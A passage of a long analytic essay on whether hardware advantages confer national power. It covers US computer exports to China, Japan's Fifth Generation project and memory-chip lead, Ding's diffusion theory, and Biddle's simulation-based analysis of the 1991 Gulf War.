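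The Cox Committee shared these criticisms and was more alarmed by the consequences. It calculated that China might have received 603 American high-performance computers since 1996, about 77 per cent of them below 4,000 MTOPS. It judged that China was using such computers for work on nuclear weapons, and warned that they might help China exploit American warhead designs, which the committee accused it of stealing. The committee conceded that it had limited information about how China used the machines.

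Its complaints about enforcement were more concrete. China agreed in June 1998 to inspections of delivered computers, but regarded American requests as non-binding, insisted that its own officials carry out the inspections, and refused any more than six months after delivery. By November the Commerce Department had completed one inspection. The department planned to have exporters obtain certificates of use from the Chinese government, which would allow more inspections, but the Chinese office responsible had a staff of five. Even a successful inspection showed only where a computer was, and officials from the American weapons laboratories told GAO that an owner could easily conceal what the computer was doing.

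It is hard to tell from the committee's figures how useful these computers were to Chinese bomb designers. Designers would need full three-dimensional simulation to judge major changes to a warhead without a test, and that required a million MTOPS or more. The most powerful American machines sold to China were rated at about 10,000 MTOPS, or 1 per cent of that. Computers rated between 2,000 and 10,000 MTOPS could help with two-dimensional models, but the committee said it was unclear exactly how much, and that this depended on China's test data and the skill of its programmers.

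## Japan's Fifth Generation project and its lead in memory chips

While the Soviet Union was still copying IBM's mainframes, Japan set out to build a kind of computer that IBM did not have. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which directed Japanese industrial policy, began a ten-year project called Fifth Generation Computer Systems. Engineers counted four earlier generations, based in turn on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips such as microprocessors. The fifth was supposed to reason. MITI was therefore linking AI progress to a hardware generation four decades before the debate about Hopper and Blackwell, although it used "generation" more broadly to mean a new type of machine with its own way of programming.

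MITI also wanted to do original research and share the results, because foreign critics accused Japan of exploiting other countries' work. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, which belongs to Japan's main computing society, the project's name was meant to suggest creative and pioneering technology.

### Machines for logical inference

MITI set up a laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), and Japanese computer makers lent it researchers. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference from a store of knowledge as the core of future computing.

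ICOT based its machines on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out how to combine them. For example, the facts might be that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Mari's parent, and the rule might be that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To find Mari's grandparents, the computer looks up her parents, then their parents, and finds Aiko. Each application of a rule or fact counts as one logical inference. Mari has two parents, so two processors can search the two sides of her family at once. ICOT wanted to spread much larger searches over hundreds of processors.

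The plan called for between 100 million and a billion inferences per second, while large computers of the early 1980s managed perhaps 10,000 to 100,000. Planned uses included expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who ran ICOT's research, considered logic programming extremely well suited to human language. *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (Fuchi, 1987) presents advanced machine translation as a typical job for the new computers.

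*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen, or about 417 million dollars, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. By 1986, ICOT had built a machine that made inferences one at a time and was still fairly close to existing computers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A byte closer to `thinking' computer*. ICOT expected its first parallel machine in 1988 and a fully working one by 1992.

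### The alarm abroad

In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned Americans about the project. They expected knowledge to become the main source of national wealth and argued that Japan would gain supremacy if it led in the machines that process knowledge. They wanted the United States to start its own national effort. They made both the capability claim and the strategic claim before the project's outcome was known. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems and had helped found companies that sold them, so he had both expertise and a commercial interest in the field.

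The American government responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a military programme for advanced chips, new computer designs and AI software. It spent about a billion dollars over ten years, more than twice ICOT's budget. American companies also formed a joint research venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Japan had invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project, but Britain started its own Alvey Programme, which funded research in information technology and knowledge engineering from 1984 to 1990. The American programme produced useful research on parallel computers but, despite its larger budget, it also did not achieve the machine intelligence it had promised.

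### What the project built

ICOT built its parallel machines, and together with their software they reached about 150 million inferences per second, within the planned range. It also created a working language, KL1, for logic programs that run on many processors at once. But the applications remained demonstrations, and the computers were a commercial failure. The project met its hardware target but missed its goal for AI, which is strong evidence that a new hardware generation is not sufficient for more capable AI.

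Part of the difficulty was that speed helps little with this kind of search. If a program can choose among ten rules at every step, a chain of reasoning ten steps long has ten billion possible paths (10^10). A machine that checks 150 million paths per second would check them all in about a minute, but a chain of 15 steps has 10^15 paths and would take 77 days. A computer a thousand times faster could search chains only three steps longer in the same time, because each step multiplies the number of paths by ten. Programmers can go much further by telling the program which paths to ignore, but this requires knowledge about the problem.

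People had to supply that knowledge by hand, and companies that bought expert systems in the 1980s found that the rules took a long time to write, needed constant repair and failed on cases their authors had not foreseen. Other researchers were trying methods that learn from examples. By 1990 a group at IBM was working on a translation system that used the English and French records of the Canadian parliament to estimate which words and phrases corresponded. Machine translation, which Fuchi had considered a natural task for logic machines, later advanced mainly through such methods.

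Ordinary computers also improved faster than a small laboratory could redesign special ones. From the mid-1980s, microprocessor speeds grew by roughly 50 per cent a year. At that rate, a special machine that starts out five times faster loses its advantage in four years (1.5⁴ ≈ 5). Sun workstations and later personal computers had large markets to pay for each new version, and they could run logic programs as well as other software. ICOT had built its hardware to suit one method of AI, whereas in what the computer scientist Sara Hooker later called the hardware lottery, a method succeeds because it happens to suit existing hardware.

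Despite this failure, fast hardware proved important to AI. Methods that learn from examples needed enormous amounts of computation, which parallel machines eventually supplied. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were wrong about which machines and methods would matter, and a country that had followed their advice exactly would have invested in the wrong ones.

### The lead in memory chips

Japanese companies had far more success with a conventional product, dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). These chips hold the data and programs that a computer is using, and manufacturers sell them in huge numbers. American companies dominated the early market, but Japanese companies came to hold 76 per cent of world DRAM sales, according to Ding's doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021). Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM chip, stopped making them in 1985. In 1986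 Japanese companies overtook American ones in total semiconductor sales worldwide, and by 1988 they had about half of the market.

Japan's lead extended well beyond memory chips. An American government working group estimated that the United States lost the lead to Japan in more than 75 per cent of critical semiconductor technologies between 1980 and 1987. American companies lost market share in 35 of 37 categories of electronics between 1984 and 1990. The United States had a trade surplus with Japan in computers in 1980 but a $6 billion deficit by 1988, and by one count Japan produced more computers than the United States in 1990.

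Many Americans concluded that Japan would soon have the stronger economy. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund, recalls that this fear gripped the policy establishment. Ding collects many of the predictions. Clyde Prestowitz, a former trade negotiator, declared Japan the undisputed economic champion of the world. Henry Kissinger expected it to become a major military power as well. In 1989, after 550 interviews, a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that the United States was losing to Japan in eight manufacturing industries, including semiconductors and computers. In a 1990 poll, 58 per cent of Americans said Japan's economic power threatened American security more than the Soviet armed forces did. The political scientist Samuel Huntington was among the sceptics, and in 1988 he called claims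 of Japan's coming technological supremacy "impressionistic".

### Two theories of how technology makes a state powerful

Political scientists had a theory, called leading-sector theory, that justified the alarm. According to the theory, a technological breakthrough creates a new industry that grows much faster than the rest of the economy. The country that dominates innovation in this industry earns monopoly profits while its rivals are still learning. Growth then spreads to the industry's suppliers and customers, and the leading country overtakes the others. The usual examples are cotton textiles in Britain and chemicals in Germany. William Thompson, a leading-sector theorist, calculated in 1990 that Japan's leading industries had outgrown America's since 1960 and identified Japan as the main challenger for world leadership.

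Ding proposes a different sequence, which he calls diffusion theory. It begins with a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, which becomes more valuable as people invent other things to go with it. For decades it does little for the economy, because firms first have to redesign their work around it. All advanced countries can obtain the technology, but they differ in how many people can adapt it to a warehouse, a bank or a hospital. The country that trains many such people spreads the technology through more industries. Its productivity rises across the economy, and over time it pulls ahead.

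The theories make different predictions about the same technology:

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| What gives a country its advantage | Dominating production of the new technology | Using the technology widely |
| Where productivity grows | In a few new industries and those close to them | In most industries |
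| Which institutions help most | Top laboratories, large business groups and government support for chosen industries | Schools and universities that train many ordinary engineers |
| Forecast for Japan in the 1980s | Japan overtakes the United States | Japan falls short unless it also leads in using computers |

Ding first tested the theories on two earlier industrial revolutions. He finds that British growth accelerated as iron machinery spread through many trades, after the early cotton boom that is often used to explain Britain's rise. He credits a large supply of skilled mechanics, some of whom learned at evening lectures. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the best chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain in productivity. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American mechanical engineers introduced in one industry after another.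 His book also statistically compares training in software engineering and computer use across many countries.

Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he studied these cases for lessons about AI and other emerging technologies. In both earlier cases a new country took the lead, but it is debatable which technology put it there. Japan is more useful for testing leading-sector theory because it had the technology but, contrary to the forecast, did not take the lead.

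### Computers in Japanese and American industry

Japan's income per person reached 81 per cent of the American level in 1990 but had dropped to 73 per cent by 2007. Total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, also rose and then fell relative to America's. It was half the American level in 1955, within 5 per cent of it in 1991, and 83 per cent of it by 2009. Japan's annual productivity growth fell from an average of 2.4 per cent between 1983 and 1991 to 0.2 per cent in the 1990s.

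Computers also took a long time to raise productivity in the United States. In the 1960s banks were using them for statements and airlines for reservations, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth sped up only after 1995, when firms had bought more computers, connected them and reorganised their work. Ding takes this delay as support for his account, since Japan dominated electronics before computers made much difference to the wider economy.

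Japanese industry was good at making information technology even then, and productivity in the industries that produced it accelerated about as much as in the United States. The two countries differed in the industries that used it, above all in services such as shops and banks. In the United States, service industries that used information technology heavily added just over 0.2 percentage points to annual national labour productivity growth in the first half of the 1990s, and more than 1.2 points in the second half. In Japan, their contribution fell from just over 0.6 points to less than 0.2.

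The gap in computer use between Japan and the United States widened during the 1990s. South Korea, which was less innovative in computers than Japan, also overtook it in the rate of computer use. Japan's productivity growth recovered after 2000 as information technology improved a wider range of industries, but by then Japan was at least five years behind the United States.

These figures fit diffusion theory well, but they do not separate the effect of computers from everything else that changed in shops and banks during those years, such as regulation, competition and bad loans. A difference of one percentage point a year would add up to about 5 per cent over five years. By comparison, Japan's income per person fell by about 10 per cent relative to America's between 1990 and 2007. The gap in services was therefore large enough to matter a great deal, even if computers caused only part of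 it.

### The training of software engineers

Ding attributes Japan's slow adoption mainly to a shortage of software engineers, meaning the many programmers who adapt known techniques to a company's needs more than the few who invent new ones. American universities more than tripled the number of bachelor's degrees in computer science they awarded each year between 1979 and 1989. The University of Tokyo didn't set up a separate computer science department until 1991, 26 years after Stanford. Japan's computing society revised its model curriculum in 1997 and 2007, each time following American revisions made six years earlier.

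Ding also cites an estimate of how many people entered the profession each year. The American figure, which counts graduates and immigrants, was 68 per cent higher than the Japanese one in 1995 and nearly three times as high by 2001. But the United States had more than twice as many people. Relative to population, its inflow was about a fifth smaller than Japan's in 1995 and perhaps 30 per cent larger in 2001, so on this measure the American advantage appeared too late to explain much of the productivity boom that began in 1995. As Ding points out, the comparison probably exaggerates the Japanese inflow, because it assumes that half of certain foreign workers went into computing. It also leaves out the engineers each country already had.

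In *Academic Entrepreneurship*, Cole (2013) compared how Japan and the United States taught computing and found that counting degrees can be misleading. In 2007, 53 per cent of Japanese software engineers were university graduates, compared with 48 per cent of American software engineers in 2008. But many of the Japanese graduates had studied subjects other than computing. Japanese specialists believed that well over half of the country's software engineers had no formal education in computing and had learned at work, although Cole could not find comprehensive figures to confirm this. About 20 per cent of American software engineers had a postgraduate degree, twice the Japanese share.

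Cole's history of the universities gives better evidence of what went wrong. When the universities expanded computing in the 1980s, they lacked qualified teachers, so many hired retired executives from companies such as Hitachi and Fujitsu. Most of these men knew mainframes, which personal computers and networks were then replacing. Established engineering departments resisted giving up student places. After a 1991 reform, universities also had surplus teachers they could not dismiss, while the education ministry allowed few fields other than information technology to grow. Cole accuses administrators of sabotaging the new departments.

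Japanese computer makers had the same attachment to older machines. They had succeeded by following IBM's mainframe design, and Cole criticises them for continuing to build new generations of larger mainframes while software became the more valuable part of the product. Leading firms were also reluctant to hire computer science graduates, so training more of them might have achieved less than diffusion theory suggests.

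Ashish Arora, Lee Branstetter and Matej Drev tested whether a shortage of skills or managers' attitudes were to blame. They reasoned that managers who undervalued software would neglect it everywhere, whereas a shortage at home would push Japanese companies to do their software research abroad. The patent data suggested a shortage, because software made up a much larger share of patents at Japanese companies' American subsidiaries than at their parent companies. Cole doubts this test because it used American patents for both groups, and companies choose carefully which inventions to patent abroad because foreign applications cost more. A subsidiary might also patent more software because its products were intended for American customers.

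### The 2025 roundtable

Five scholars of politics and history reviewed Ding's book in the journal *Asia Policy*, and he replied. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) mostly accept that earlier writers paid too much attention to leading sectors. Their criticisms are about what else could explain Japan's failure and whether anyone can use the theory to make predictions.

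David Kang, a specialist in East Asian politics, thinks Japan was too small to overtake the United States. He gives 1990s populations of 130 million for Japan and 350 million for the United States, which means Japan would have needed three times the American income per person to match the American economy. But the American population was about 250 million in 1990, and Ding corrects the ratio of Japan's population to America's to about half. Japan would still have needed twice the American income per person, which almost nobody expected.

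Ding answers that he measures power by combining an economy's size with its efficiency, and that by this measure the Japanese challenge was real. In the early 1990s Japan's income per person peaked at around 85 per cent of America's and its total output at 71 per cent. These two figures can't come from the same exchange rate, because a country with half America's population and 85 per cent of its income per person would have about 43 per cent of its total output. The 71 per cent figure most likely reflects the strong yen, which made Japan look richer in dollars than it was in goods. Kang's objection is therefore stronger than Ding's reply suggests, at least where power means total resources. It is weaker against the productivity comparison, in which Japan nearly caught up and then fell back.

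Kang also blames politics and a loss of urgency. He attributes Japan's economic growth of less than 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019 to governments that avoided necessary reforms. Ding's reply does not address this argument, which is hard to separate from Ding's own explanation because governments that avoid reform may also leave universities and service industries unchanged.

Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international politics, calls Ding's theory persuasive about the past but of limited use for the future, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, and the gains arrive decades later, after the politicians who paid for them have left office. Ding points to a method that counts how many fields of technology mention an invention in their patents. He also thinks governments can learn from the theory what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students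 who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. He considers it policymakers' job to judge whether they can follow his advice.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, also political scientists, want Ding to specify beforehand which institutions spread a technology well. Otherwise a theorist can find something good about the schools in a country where computers spread and call it the cause. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify the institutions precisely, since they ranged from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees. He argues that their function stayed the same and suggests that decentralised systems may adapt faster. This suggestion fits Cole's account of Japanese universities, but nobody in the roundtable tests it. The historian Victor Seow raises a related measurement problem, which is that a technology can be counted as widespread even if people use it badly or fail to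 maintain it.

### How far Japan separates the theories

Leading-sector theorists can reply that their theory was right, but its followers misjudged which products mattered and Japan dominated the wrong sectors. The United States kept its lead in Intel's microprocessors and Microsoft's packaged software, which became more profitable than memory in the 1990s. Japan also lost its lead in memory to the South Korean company Samsung, which became the largest DRAM maker in the early 1990s. Ding objects that Intel and Microsoft's profits cannot explain why productivity rose in American shops and offices, and that both companies sometimes slowed the spread of computers by withholding their technical plans.

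His objection has some force, but the United States led in both software and the use of computers. A country that dominated software but used computers poorly would be a better test of the theories. The reply also comes after the fact, since leading-sector theorists in the 1980s named consumer electronics and semiconductors as the leading sectors.

Japan is weaker evidence for Ding's own theory, and he calls its support "muted". He explains that a country can fail to take the lead for many reasons, so the absence of one possible cause proves little. Japan also had other troubles. Share and land prices collapsed after 1989, leaving banks with enormous bad loans, and the working-age population began to fall in the mid-1990s as the country aged.

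An explanation based on computers also fits the timing poorly, because Japanese productivity growth stalled in the early 1990s, several years before computers raised productivity growth in the United States. Slow diffusion can help explain why America pulled away after 1995, but something else must have stopped Japan's advance before then. The collapse in property and share prices is the obvious candidate.

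Bad lending during Japan's banking crisis may also account for some of the productivity gap in the later years that Ding attributes to skills. The economists Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap found that Japanese banks kept lending to failing companies to avoid admitting losses. These companies held on to workers and customers that healthier competitors could have used. They were especially common in construction, property, trade and services, which include some of the industries that made poor use of computers. A shop chain that survives on cheap loans has little reason to reorganise around new software, however many programmers it could hire.

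Neither theory had to account for a country that could not obtain the hardware. Japan sold its memory chips around the world, and American computer makers used them in their machines. When the two governments agreed in 1986 to stop Japanese companies from selling chips below cost, memory became more expensive and American computer makers complained. Japan's lead in production gave it little advantage in use, because any American bank could buy a computer with the same memory. Exchanging the two countries' chip factories would have moved profits and jobs but hardly changed what an office in either country could do with a computer.

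## The Gulf War of 1991: better equipment or better skill

Japan sold its memory chips to its rivals, but countries at war do not sell each other their newest equipment, so a hardware lead should matter more between them. In 1991 the United States and its allies fought Iraq with military electronics that the Iraqi army largely lacked. Thermal sights let American tank crews see warm objects through darkness and dust, guided bombs could hit single vehicles, and satellite navigation helped divisions cross open desert.

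Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. The American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks, then attacked on the ground on 24 February 1991. It stopped four days later, after driving the Iraqi forces out of Kuwait.

### Unexpectedly low casualties and the "revolution in military affairs"

Most observers expected the coalition to win, but with far more casualties than it suffered. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) reports that it lost 240 dead out of 795,000 troops, or about one in 3,300. Israel's loss rate was more than ten times as high when it defeated its Arab neighbours in six days in 1967, and Germany's was more than twenty times as high in its quick victories over Poland and France. The best published forecast of coalition casualties was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

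Many military writers credited electronics for the victory. A *revolution in military affairs* (RMA) occurs when new technology, and the doctrine and organisation that exploit it, make older ways of fighting obsolete. According to the version that became popular after 1991, precise air and missile strikes would dominate war, and the struggle for better information would replace the great tank battles planners had expected. Marshal Ogarkov's warnings about American electronics now seemed right.

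Rochlin and Demchak write that the easy victory brought calls to invest in "brilliant" weapons, while critics objected from the start that after the first few days the fighting had looked more like a training exercise. The enthusiasm continued, and Malkasian recounts in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that the bombing campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo seemed to confirm that the United States could achieve its goals largely from the air. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) criticises Chinese officers who studied the war for adopting the American idea of a revolution in military affairs and paying too little attention to the coalition's better training.

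Supporters of the RMA warned that an army that kept its old methods would be defeated as France was in 1940. France had at least as many tanks as Germany, and its best models had thicker armour and better guns than most German ones. But it spread many of its tanks out to support infantry and expected battles to unfold slowly under central control. Germany massed its tanks in ten armoured divisions with their own infantry and artillery, and sent seven of these through the Ardennes forest while the best French units advanced into Belgium. France asked for an armistice within six weeks. Doctrine explains much of this result, but Germany also had more tank radios and a stronger air force, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of doctrine.

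### The explanations Biddle rejected

Biddle thought that neither air power, better tanks nor Iraqi weakness could alone explain such low losses. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived the bombing. The Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, lost less than 24 per cent of its tanks to the bombing, compared with 48 per cent for Iraqi forces in the area as a whole. Conscripts at the border surrendered in large numbers, but the Guard and some regular divisions fought back with at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles. In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks had destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks. At that rate, the 1,200 Iraqi vehicles would have destroyed 160 (1,200 × 300 ÷ 2,250), but they destroyed only about 40.

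Better tanks don't fully explain the outcome either. The US Marines attacked mostly in M60A1s, a 1960s model without thermal sights, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its modern M1A1s. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s nearly always lost mock battles against a resident force that simulated an enemy with Soviet T-72s, the Republican Guard's main tank. The resident force knew the ground and fought there constantly, which strengthens the case that practice can outweigh equipment.

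Biddle agreed that the Iraqis fought badly, but he objected that other armies, such as the Italians whom Britain defeated in North Africa in 1941, had fought just as badly and still inflicted heavier losses. This objection is the weakest step in his argument, because nobody had measured whether the gap in skill was wider in 1991 than in earlier wars, and he admitted that such gaps are hard to measure.

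His own explanation was that Iraqi mistakes created opportunities that the coalition could exploit more fully with its new weapons than it could have with older ones. He tested this explanation on one unusually well-recorded battle.

### The Battle of 73 Easting

On the afternoon of 26 February, three American cavalry troops scouting ahead of larger forces ran into a Republican Guard brigade near 73 Easting, a north–south map line. Each troop had 20 to 30 armoured vehicles. The Strategy Bridge's *Eagle Troop at the Battle of 73 Easting*, a first-person account, describes morning fog and then a sandstorm, which grounded the regiment's helicopters for more than half the day.

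The Iraqis had made it easy for the attackers. They had piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground, which gave away their positions and did not stop American shells. Their forward observers sent no warning. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to stay away from their vehicles, and many ran for air-raid shelters when the first shells landed because they thought aircraft were attacking.

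Thermal sights gave the American tanks a range advantage of more than 1,600 metres in the storm. At 18 kilometres an hour, the regiment's average speed that day, a tank takes over five minutes to cover that distance. Its crew can fire throughout that time at an enemy who can't see it. One American tank destroyed three targets in less than ten seconds. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles in the battle. Their fire destroyed one Bradley, a lightly armoured American vehicle, and killed one soldier.

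### Refighting the battle on a computer

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, reconstructed the battle with the Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Researchers surveyed the battlefield soon after the fighting, interviewed the participants, and then played the reconstruction back to the soldiers to resolve contradictions. Christenson and Zirkle (1992) explain in *73 Easting Battle Replication* how they entered each vehicle's position and route into Janus, an Army combat simulation.

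Janus calculates which targets each crew can see and uses probabilities to decide whether a shot hits and what damage it does. For instance, if a shot has a 50 per cent chance of hitting and a hit has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the target, each shot has a 40 per cent chance of destroying it. Results vary from run to run, so researchers average the results of several runs.

The American force in the battle had 68 armoured vehicles. Biddle started from a version in which the Iraqis made two mistakes: their positions were poor and they lacked warning of the attack. He then corrected the mistakes, took away American equipment or made the American attack less skilful.

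| Iraqi defence | American attack | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions, no warning | As in the real battle | 2 |
| Poor positions, warning | As in the real battle | about 2 |
| Good positions, no warning | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Good positions, warning | As in the real battle | almost 50 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions, warning | No thermal sights | 39 |
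| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Vehicles strung out in small groups | more than 25 |

In the good positions, each Iraqi tank waited at the bottom of a ramp below ground level while only its commander looked out. When he saw a target, the tank drove up to fire. Thermal sights could not detect the hidden tanks, so the fighting took place at close range and the Americans lost most of their advantage. In these runs, control of the air helped the Americans indirectly, by keeping Iraqi crews out of their vehicles. A timely warning would have brought the crews back, so the Americans lost about as many vehicles when the Iraqis had a warning as when the Americans did not control the air.

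The effect of each factor on American losses depended on the others. Correcting one Iraqi mistake raised those losses by at most three vehicles, but correcting both raised them by nearly 50. Taking away the Americans' thermal sights raised them by 14 vehicles when the Iraqis had no warning and by 37 when they had warning. Biddle concluded that technology and the difference in skill had multiplied each other's effects. Advanced weapons made mistakes far more damaging, but an army that made almost none could still inflict heavy losses.

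He concluded more broadly that new weapons would widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies in future wars but hardly change wars between equally skilled ones, and that the United States should therefore not cut training to pay for faster modernisation. But none of these runs combined a good Iraqi defence with older American equipment, so they do not show how much the new equipment helped against a skilled defender. Even in the run with almost 50 American losses, the Iraqis lost about 30 vehicles, and they might have lost far fewer to an attacker with older sights.

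### What a simulation can and cannot prove

A simulation can rerun a battle with one thing changed, so it is useful for testing whether an explanation is consistent and how its parts interact. The results still depend on what the programmers assumed about sights, shells and soldiers.

Reproducing the real battle's result is a useful check on a simulation, but a simulation can match the total losses without matching how they happened. Christenson and Zirkle's simulation came close to the real vehicle losses, but its American tanks fired 477 rounds, while the real ones had fired 125. They lacked data on the depleted uranium shells that American tanks had used. They simulated the sandstorm by limiting ordinary sights to 400 metres, and had funding for only three runs of each case.

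Skill is even harder to represent. Janus gives every soldier American-level ability unless the user adds specific mistakes, so even in Biddle's starting case the Iraqi crews shot and coordinated better than the real ones. Removing the two mistakes produced something close to an American-quality defence with Iraqi equipment. Biddle acknowledged this and warned that better digging and a working radio would not have turned the Republican Guard into such a force. The run supports his claim about high skill in general, but it greatly exaggerates what those two improvements could have achieved.

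How the Iraqi tanks were dug in also mattered. Army analysts ran their own version in which the tanks were partly dug in, with their turrets always exposed. The results were much closer to Biddle's runs with only one mistake corrected, in which American losses stayed very low.

Christenson and Zirkle gave technology more of the credit. In their simulations, turning the Iraqi vehicles to face the attack made little difference by itself. But when the Iraqis also had thermal sights, the Americans lost nearly two vehicles for every Iraqi one. With thermal sights and all their vehicles facing the attack, the Iraqis destroyed about 65 of the 67 American vehicles on average. The researchers concluded that the American advantage in sensors was a major cause of the simulated result. Weather also affected the outcome, since the two sides' losses were nearly equal in clear air with American tactics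 unchanged.

Changing the equipment could therefore reverse the outcome of the simulated battle as completely as changing the skill. This supports Biddle's view that equipment and skill interacted, but it doesn't show that skill mattered more.

### The replies of 1997

Three critical replies appeared in *International Security*, the journal that had published Biddle's article. Biddle (1997) answered them point by point in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*.

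Daryl Press argued that either better equipment or better skill would have been enough for a rout. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with less advanced equipment beat back an Iraqi attack without loss, which suggested skill was sufficient. At Wadi al-Batin, Iraqi tanks failed to penetrate the front of the M1A1 even at very close range, which suggested technology was sufficient.

Biddle replied that Burqan was a poor test because the Marines were mostly defending, which is usually safer than attacking prepared positions. He also denied that the M1A1 was nearly invulnerable. At Wadi al-Batin, the Iraqis had at least 76 T-72s and scored only between four and 11 hits, but they destroyed four M1A1s by hitting their thinner side or rear armour. Skilled defenders look for such shots, and in the Second World War about 70 per cent of German gun hits on Sherman tanks struck the sides or rear.

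Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Press wanted to explain why the coalition won so easily, and Biddle why so few of its soldiers died. Press has a strong case on the first question, because most people had expected the coalition to win and there is little reason to think it would have lost with older tanks. Biddle has the better answer on casualties. The strategic claim concerns which side gains the advantage, so the war gives it less support than the casualty figures suggest. But expected casualties can affect whether a country fights at all. The US Senate authorised the war by only 52 votes to 47, after a debate in which opponents warned of heavy losses.

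Biddle also suspected that the result would have been similar if the Iraqis had had American equipment and used it as badly as their own. In his view, the coalition's weapons had to be as lethal as those of 1991 but not better than Iraq's, although a very large technological disadvantage would still have been disabling. Christenson and Zirkle's simulation runs with thermal sights on both sides point the other way. But the simulated Iraqis could shoot as well as Americans, so the runs don't establish what the real Iraqi army would have done with better tanks.

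Thomas Keaney thought Biddle had underrated the bombing. In his view, it had left Iraqi soldiers unable or unwilling to respond, and 73 Easting was one of the few places where they had massed for a real defence. Biddle answered that this battle involved only about 100 of at least 1,200 armoured vehicles in an Iraqi force that stretched across more than 80 kilometres, and that the other battles against this force had ended much the same way. After the ground attack began, Iraq had also moved about five divisions into its path, which it could not have done if bombing had paralysed the whole army. Press (2001) likewise concluded in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* that air power was neither sufficient nor necessary for the victory.

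Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts stressed "situation awareness", meaning how well each side knew what was happening around it. They also stressed friction, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the accidents and confusion that upset plans in war. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, Watts used the Gulf War to show that friction persists despite new technology. Mahnken and Watts accused Biddle of building a theory on a simulation of one short battle and of blaming Iraqi soldiers for weaknesses that the bombing had caused.

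The complaint about a single battle is only partly fair, since most of Biddle's article analysed the rest of the war. On the bombing, he pointed out that the Iraqi army had shown little more skill in its 1980s war with Iran, when it faced no serious air threat, though he conceded that air power made these weaknesses worse. He also found situation awareness too vague to test, and noted that Iraqi attacks at Burqan and Khafji had surprised the coalition but still failed. Mahnken and Watts had a stronger argument when they said that one war could not rule out a future military revolution. Biddle had written the same in 1996, but he thought that anyone predicting a revolution had to provide the evidence.

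Skill is also hard to separate from the technology that helps produce it. Christenson and Zirkle attributed the confidence of American soldiers partly to exercises at the training centre and to combat simulations. Electronics had therefore helped the American army before it reached Iraq, which complicates any thought experiment that swaps the two sides' equipment but keeps their skill the same.

### From one battle to a theory of war

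In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle expanded his argument into a theory of force employment. He used the term "modern system" for a set of methods that European armies developed during the First World War. In this system, attackers move in small independent groups and use cover, dispersion and supporting fire. Infantry, tanks and artillery protect one another. Defenders hide, arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves behind the front.

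A simple example shows why these methods protect soldiers against new weapons. Suppose 100 soldiers stand two metres apart in a square, and a shell that kills everyone within 20 metres lands in the middle. All of them die. If they stand 50 metres apart, the same shell landing beside one soldier kills only that soldier. A new shell that kills everyone within 40 metres covers four times the area but still kills only one. However, scattered soldiers are harder to command and depend on junior leaders to make good decisions. Many armies lack such leaders, and rulers who fear a coup may not want them.

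Biddle picked two battles in which the usual measures of strength predicted the wrong result. In Operation Michael, the German offensive against the British in March 1918, the Germans broke through and advanced about 40 miles, even though machine guns, trenches and artillery favoured the defence, few tanks took part, and neither side had a great advantage in numbers on the Western Front as a whole. Biddle attributed this to skilled German assault tactics and to a British defence that placed too many troops near the front. Tactics were not the only cause, since thick fog on the first morning and a stretched British line also helped the Germans. Germany suffered an estimated 250,000 casualties in the attack, which did not win the war.

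In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, Britain attacked near Caen in Normandy with three armoured divisions after a huge bombardment by Allied aircraft. The attack should have succeeded, but it gained ground without breaking through. The Germans had prepared positions several miles deep, and British tanks often moved ahead of the infantry meant to protect them. According to Biddle's 1996 article, the Germans had only 230 tanks but knocked out 500 British and Canadian ones. Other counts are lower because crews repaired many of the damaged tanks. Historians dispute whether General Montgomery wanted a breakthrough or mainly meant to keep German tanks away from the American sector, so the battle is more clearly a failure of tactics than of strategy.

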